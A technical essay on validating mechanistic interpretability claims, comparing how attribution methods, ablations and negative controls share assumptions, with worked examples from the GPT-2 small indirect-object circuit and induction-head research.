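More prompts reduce only the part of the error that varies between prompts. Suppose that, in the model with three flags, using many more prompts cuts each method's individual error rate from 10% to 1%. The likelihood ratio would rise from 14.6 to 19.4, just below the ceiling of 20. Halving the shared failure rate to 2.5%, while keeping the individual error rates at 10%, would raise the ratio from 14.6 to 28.

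Narrower confidence intervals have the same limitation. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, developed intervals for patching results that remain valid even if a researcher checks repeatedly and stops when the results look convincing. In GPT-2 small, restoring sets of 3 to 13 attention heads recovered 96% to 97% of the indirect-object behaviour. With 2,000 samples, a standard interval of this kind extended 7 percentage points on either side of the estimate, and an improved version extended only 0.5 points. Asiaee states that the method solves the problem of estimating a chosen quantity but does not establish whether that quantity captures the model's causal structure.

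Another of Asiaee's experiments compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept half the units in one layer. Both networks received the same swaps of internal activations between images. When each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks gave the same answer in 99% of tests. When the chance was 50%, they agreed in 69%. The interval around the second figure was less than 5 points either side, so sampling error explains little of the 30-point gap. More tests at just one setting would have made that result more precise, but would not have shown how much it depended on the setting.

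## Choosing checks that fail in different ways

To find out how much a result depends on an assumption, a researcher needs a check that doesn't rely on that assumption. Such checks exist for most of the assumptions that DLA, AtP and ablation share, though each check has assumptions of its own.

### Seven checks on one head

L9H9 is one of the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small. Suppose DLA, AtP and ablation all give it a high score for choosing "Mary" over "John".

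| Assumption in doubt | Check on L9H9 | What the check still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The metric changes at a steady rate | Patch the head and run the model | The baseline, metric and prompts, and one head at a time |
| The baseline is suitable | Compare zero, a mean and a contrasting prompt | The metric and prompts, and one head at a time |
| One head at a time is enough | Remove it together with other heads | The baseline, metric and prompts, and the right choice of partners |
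| The metric and baseline reveal the head's role | Calculate from its weights what it would write | A direct path to the output, and attention to the right word |
| The head produces the behaviour | See whether both appear at the same point in training | No third change at that point |
| The result is not an accident of one network | Look for a similar head in separately trained models | The method's own biases |
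| The explanation holds for other prompts | Predict a number for a new kind of prompt | The metric, and that rival explanations predict something else |

Exact patching shows how large AtP's errors are and whether they follow a simple pattern. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) tested AtP on a small transformer. For large interventions, AtP's predictions had an average $R^2$ of 0.82. Multiplying them all by one number, fitted to 72 exact measurements of other interventions, raised this to 0.96, and fitting it to eight worked nearly as well. A single multiplier can't change the ranking of heads, so this kind of error hardly matters to someone choosing which heads to study. If the multiplier doesn't help, some heads' scores are wrong relative to others'.

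Comparing baselines is most useful when the head's supposed role predicts how its effect will differ between them. Suppose L9H9 copies the name it attends to and adds 1 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". On a prompt with the names swapped, it would add −1, and its average over prompts with unrelated names would be about 0. Its direct effect should then be 1 with a zero or mean baseline and 2 with the swapped prompt. A head that always favoured "Mary" by 1 would also have an effect of 1 with the zero baseline, but 0 with the other two, so zero ablation alone can't distinguish the two heads.

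Ablating components together tests whether they are redundant. On one template, Erramilli found that ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.46 and ablating the eight backups lowered it by 0.35. Ablating all eleven heads lowered it by 1.87, more than twice the sum. Across eight kinds of prompt, the joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects by an average of 1.08 with a mean baseline and 1.27 with a zero baseline, so the redundancy appears with either baseline.

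The copy test described earlier works from the weights. Wang and colleagues took a name's vector from near the start of the model and multiplied it by the head's matrices and the unembedding. This needs no baseline or logit difference. But, like DLA, it skips the later layers, so it would miss any erasure there. It also assumes the head attends fully to the name, so the attention patterns matter too.

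A researcher can use training dynamics by saving snapshots of the model during training and checking whether a head starts copying names when the model starts solving the task. A match in timing is weak evidence if there are few snapshots. With 15 snapshots there are 14 intervals, so two unrelated sudden changes would fall in the same interval 7% of the time if every interval were equally likely. The real figure is probably higher because models learn a lot early in training.

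The label L9H9 doesn't carry over to a separately trained model, so a researcher has to search for a head that attends and copies in the same way. Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium and found that, as in GPT-2 small, only a few heads affected the logits directly, but not all of them attended to the two names. Repeating an analysis in another model can't detect a bias in the method itself, because a method that favours heads with long output vectors will do so in every model.

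Quantitative predictions are demanding because they can fail by being too large or too small. Wang and colleagues studied the four S-inhibition heads, which turn the name movers' attention away from John. These heads signal both where John's name first appeared and which name it was. The team patched in outputs from six sets of prompts in which each signal was normal or reversed, or, for the name signal, random. The logit difference was close to

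$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

where $P$ is 1 for a normal position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 for a normal, random or reversed name signal. With only the position reversed, the formula gives −1.32, and the measured value was −0.99. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. However, the two coefficients describe the same six results, so this is a good fit and not yet a prediction.

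*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud) sets a stricter standard by fixing the criteria before generating the test data. In a test on 300 newly trained recurrent networks, 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed. These failures show that the test can reject a hypothesis, which makes the two successes more convincing.

None of these seven checks questions whether a whole head is the right component to score.

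### Three negative controls

A negative control is a case where a method should find nothing or find something different. Each control below could undermine an agreement that otherwise looks strong.

The first is a network with random weights. A researcher can run DLA, AtP and ablation on an untrained copy of GPT-2 small and correlate their scores across heads. If the scores correlate at 0.88 in the trained model and 0.85 in the untrained one, most of the agreement comes from the formulas and the architecture. For the copy test, the researcher can randomise only L9H9's weights. If the head still passes, the test doesn't detect copying.

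Applying the same methods to an unrelated behaviour tests whether the result is specific, as in the invented matrix. If every method also ranks L9H9 near the top for choosing between a singular and a plural verb, their agreement gives little reason to call it a "name mover". Removing L9H9 and measuring both behaviours shows whether the model uses the head for both or the methods just favour it.

The last control compares a circuit with random circuits of the same size. If $k$ of $n$ random circuits do at least as well, the *p*-value is

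$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

so at least 19 random circuits are needed to reach 5%. This control can be too easy to pass. The published indirect-object circuit has 26 heads, and a random set of 26 of the 144 heads contains all three name movers only 0.5% of the time. Almost any circuit that includes them should therefore beat the random ones. A stricter version keeps the name movers and picks the other 23 heads at random. If those circuits do as well as the published one, its score is no evidence for the other 23 heads.

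### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues made the same four choices in producing most of their evidence. They measured the logit difference, used their own sentence templates, treated whole heads as components, and took replacement values from prompts with three unrelated names.

| Evidence | Result | Which of the four choices it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Path patching, one head at a time | Three name movers act directly, and four S-inhibition heads steer them | All four |
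| Attention patterns | Name movers give the right name 59% of their attention on average | Templates, heads |
| Attention compared with output | Correlation above 0.81 | Templates, heads |
| Copy test on weights | Above 95%, against under 20% for an average head | Heads |
| Position and name signals | Two added effects fit with a 7% error | Metric, templates, heads |
| Repeated random tokens | Several earlier heads attend as their names suggest | Heads |
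| Removing all the name movers | The logit difference falls by only 5% | All four |
| Running the circuit alone | It keeps 87% of the logit difference | All four |
| Removing the same heads from circuit and model | The two can differ by up to 3.09 | All four |
| Testing whether each head is needed | Each matters by at least 1% in some setting | All four |
| Repeating both names in the prompt | The model prefers the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7% | Metric |

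The five rows marked "all four" are much weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because misleading replacement prompts could make all five wrong together.

The name movers have the best support, because their attention, their weights and the patching results all indicate the same role. However, the copy test and the comparison of attention with output share one more assumption with DLA, because all three read a head's output directly.

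The random-token test also supports Wang and colleagues' description of L4H11, which Zhang and Wang instead described as detecting repeated tokens. On random sequences, L4H11 and L2H2 attended to the previous token more than any other heads did.

The 87% result is weaker evidence for the full list of heads. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the heads that write against the right name, and three heads with less clear attention patterns. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46. The score therefore gives no reason to include the other 13 heads.

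The completeness test was meant to justify including them. It removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and the two should still behave similarly. They did when the team removed heads at random or one group at a time. But a search for the sets of heads whose removal made the two differ most found gaps of up to 3.09, compared with a normal logit difference of 3.56. The smaller circuit did about equally badly.

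The MLP layers show a similar problem. The model still performed well when any one MLP layer after the first was removed, but removing all of these layers together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The 87% test can't detect this gap in the explanation because it leaves every MLP layer running.

In the test on new prompts, adding a sentence that repeated Mary's name cut the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23. The control, a sentence that repeated John's name, raised it slightly, so extra text alone doesn't explain the fall. But any explanation in which the model detects repeated names predicts this result, whichever heads are responsible. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit. They also list checks they didn't have time for, including analyzing the weights of the heads that detect duplicates.

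Later work has tested the baseline and the one-at-a-time assumption much more than the others. Erramilli found that the name movers interact more strongly with the negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, than with the backups. The negative name movers write against names that other heads have copied. Removing these two heads raised the logit difference by 2.27 on average, and removing the name movers alone lowered it by 0.30. If the effects simply added, removing both groups would have raised it by 1.97. It rose by only 0.14, probably because the negative heads had little left to write against once the name movers were gone. The ranking of the interactions was the same with mean and zero baselines. These tests still use the logit difference and whole heads.

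Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the circuit calls it "causally suggestive", two levels below "triangulated", because the circuit's specificity, the control of confounds, the reliability of the measurements and the exclusion of alternative explanations are all untested or weak. On specificity, only one of the twelve cells in the audit's grid of three ablated circuits and four tasks has a result. That criticism is fair, but the audit also makes mistakes. It credits Wang and colleagues with a comparison to random components that they don't report, and it treats the 87% that the circuit keeps by itself as the drop from removing it.

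### Induction heads

An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs", the head attends to "Dursley" and raises its logit. The induction head usually relies on a head in an earlier layer that records the previous token at each position.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) makes the narrow claim that induction heads exist and continue patterns. It also makes a broader claim that they may account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict text better as it reads more of it. The team measured this ability as the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token.

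| Argument | Result | Shared assumption | Evidence for large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | The in-context measure | Correlational |
| Changed architecture | Making the heads easier to form brings the learning forward | The in-context measure | Weak |
| Removing heads | In-context learning falls sharply | The in-context measure | None |
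| Other abilities | The same heads also match more abstract patterns | The choice of examples | Some examples |
| Mechanism | An analysis of small models explains how the heads work | That small models are typical | Mechanistic, for a partial role |
| Continuity | Small and large models behave similarly | That similar behaviour has a similar cause | By extrapolation |

The timing evidence comes from 34 models. In-context learning rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same period. Neither change occurred in models with one layer, which can't combine two heads in sequence. Individual predictions also changed as expected. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, models became better at completing a repeated "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", which comes after two uses of "Mrs Dursley".

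Olsson and colleagues point out that both changes could have a common cause. Models might learn at that point to combine layers, which could make induction heads and other mechanisms possible together. To investigate, the team changed the architecture so that a head could mix the key of each token with the key of the token before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

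Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns in training. A head can now find "Dursley" by its predecessor "Mrs" without help from an earlier layer. If induction heads drive in-context learning, then in-context learning should now appear in one-layer models, and it did. In deeper models, it appeared earlier than it had without the change. This is good evidence against the common-cause explanation for one-layer models, which cannot combine layers. Deeper models could still acquire other mechanisms at the same time as induction heads.

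The case for induction heads is often thought stronger than the case for the indirect-object circuit because it combines training histories, a change of architecture, ablation and weights, which could easily have disagreed. Olsson and colleagues also identified induction heads on repeated random tokens and then measured in-context learning on ordinary text, so the definition is separate from the claim. But the first three kinds of evidence all use the same measure of in-context learning. That measure stayed roughly constant after the sudden rise, and they warn that the mechanisms behind it may have continued to change.

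The evidence is strongest for small models without MLP layers, where induction heads appeared to account for almost all in-context learning. The team had no ablations for its full-scale models, and rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models as medium and correlational.

Later studies mostly strengthen the case for small models. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) cut the direct connection between first-layer heads and the output at different points in training. At the end of training, this lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. Earlier, the first-layer heads had been helping directly, so the model had also used a mechanism other than the final one. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a model's training with 19 numbers, three of which together form an induction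 head. Training only those three gave very similar but slightly faster dynamics, so the induction head in that model can emerge without changes to the other 16.

A head's label can also be misleading about its role in a circuit. Heads L5H5 and L6H9 in the indirect-object circuit pass the test for induction heads on random tokens, but in the circuit they seem to relay the position of the repeated name instead of copying the next word to the output.

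Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of induction heads reaches the verdict "triangulated". That verdict seems right for the narrow claim but too generous for the broad one. The audit also relies on path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced in a later paper, and it is unclear which experiment the audit refers to.

### Four proposals for stronger claims

In *Verdict Tier 4*, Mechanistic Validity requires a triangulated claim to have support for the same mechanism from methods with "non-overlapping assumptions". Researchers must name at least two methods and their assumptions, report how much the resulting circuits overlap, and test other prompts or model sizes. They must also make at least three predictions and confirm at least two of them with different methods. Patching with a mean and patching with a random prompt count as nearly repeating one method. A claim loses its triangulated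 status if someone later finds a hidden shared assumption.

The framework assigns the most confidence to components that every method finds. This is sensible for showing that certain heads matter, but it works badly for showing that all of them have been found. Ablating heads one at a time misses a dormant backup, so the common set excludes the backup even if a joint test detects it.

Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, varies the inputs instead of the methods. If a circuit tracks the gender of a person mentioned in a sentence to be translated into French, removing it should damage the translation. Replacing its activations with those from a sentence about a person of another gender should change the translation in the expected direction, while using activations from a sentence with the same meaning in German or Spanish should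 change little. The circuit must pass a minimum share of such tests in every language. Researchers set that minimum by running the same tests on "placebo" circuits, such as random ones, and choosing a value that few of them reach.

This rule would catch a circuit that responds to the language rather than the meaning. It wouldn't catch an error common to all activation replacements, since every test replaces activations. The rule also allows a trained map to translate activations between languages, and a flexible map might produce the expected effect by itself, as trained directions can. Giving the placebo circuits trained maps too would help reveal whether this is happening. Long presents an experimental plan but no results.

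Erramilli's procedure varies which components a researcher removes. It starts with the simplest model of their effects and adds interactions only if predictions fail on new combinations. In GPT-2 small, adding up the separate effects of the name movers, backups and negative heads gave an $R^2$ of 0.75 on held-out combinations. Including the interaction between name movers and negative heads raised this to 0.89. Including the interaction between name movers and backups instead raised it only to 0.77, probably because that interaction matters most when nearly all of both groups are missing, and few combinations remove that many. In a test on refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, the simplest model already reached 0.98, and adding interactions did not detectably improve it. The procedure gives a clear rule for when to stop, but a good fit shows only that the model predicts interventions of the kind tested.

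Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask for disclosure instead of a particular test. They want a paper to state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. The paper should then list its assumptions, test each core one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it were false. They take this norm from econometrics, and stress that a good faithfulness score does not by itself show that the proposed mechanism is the cause.

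In their audit, none of the ten papers had a section on such assumptions. They report the same for 30 papers, but the coders for the larger sample saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't have found a section in the main text. They also use Wang and colleagues' paper as an example, and unfairly say that a better paper would have tested whether the circuit was complete. Wang and colleagues did test this, and reported that the circuit failed the hardest version of the test. The proposal is still good, and it takes little work compared with the others.

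### Cost and hidden overlap

Many of these checks take a lot of compute. Retraining hundreds of small networks is feasible, but few groups could retrain a large language model even once. A researcher who can't run every check should choose the one that tests the assumption most likely to be false. For L9H9, that would be a joint ablation, because backups are known to exist. For a head that has a high AtP score but hasn't been patched exactly, it would be exact patching.

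It is also hard to show that two methods fail in different ways, because researchers can list only the assumptions they have noticed. Models with known circuits help, because researchers can use them to count joint errors. But if the methods make no joint error in $n$ independent cases, the joint error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. In the earlier likelihood-ratio example, reaching 95% confidence required a shared failure rate below 0.6%. Establishing that would take about 500 known cases without a joint error, and the known circuits would have to resemble the one under study.

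Another objection is that a long list of checks gives researchers more chances to report only favourable results. Choosing the checks and the passing scores in advance reduces this problem. So does reporting every result, including the failures, as Wang and colleagues did.

### When checks disagree

A disagreement may mean that one method is wrong, or that the methods measure different things. The first step in Erramilli's framework is to state what each method is supposed to estimate. For instance, AtP estimates a rate of change at the normal activation, while patching measures the result of fully replacing that activation.

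| Disagreement | Possible reason | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| AtP and exact patching | The metric's rate of change varies | Use the patching result |
| High DLA, low ablation | Later components erase the output or compensate | Measure how they respond |
| High zero ablation, low mean ablation | The head supplies a constant, or zero disrupts later layers | Try other constants |
| Low single scores, high joint score | The heads are redundant | Remove them in different combinations |
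| Passes the copy test, low ablation | The head can copy names but doesn't do so here, or others compensate | Check its attention, then remove it with others |

The disagreement in the first row is an error only when a researcher uses AtP to predict the patching result. The gradient can be exactly right for small changes and still poorly predict the effect of a full replacement.

Two researchers can also disagree because they chose different components. Erramilli studied small transformers compiled from programs that detect an A followed by a B. When the components included the finished detector, adding up their separate effects fully explained the output. When the components were only "the previous token is A" and "the current token is B", adding up their effects explained about half the variation, and the rest depended on the interaction between them. Researchers using these two sets of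 components would both be right, although one would report a single important component and the other would report two that work only together.

### A model statement

A paper can report an agreement and its limits in one paragraph. The following example uses Wang and colleagues' results:

Heads L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output on indirect-object prompts. Path patching and a test of the heads' weights both support this. Both tests treat whole heads as components and ignore how later attention heads respond. Path patching also depends on the logit difference, the sentence templates and replacement values from prompts with three unrelated names. The weight test uses none of these, but it assumes that the heads attend to the right name, which their attention patterns support. Removing all three heads lowers the logit difference by only 5% because other heads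 take over, so the results do not show that the model needs them. No experiment tested whether these heads matter equally for unrelated behaviours. If they do, "name mover" is too specific a description. If heads with random weights also pass the weight test, passing it is not evidence that these heads copy names.
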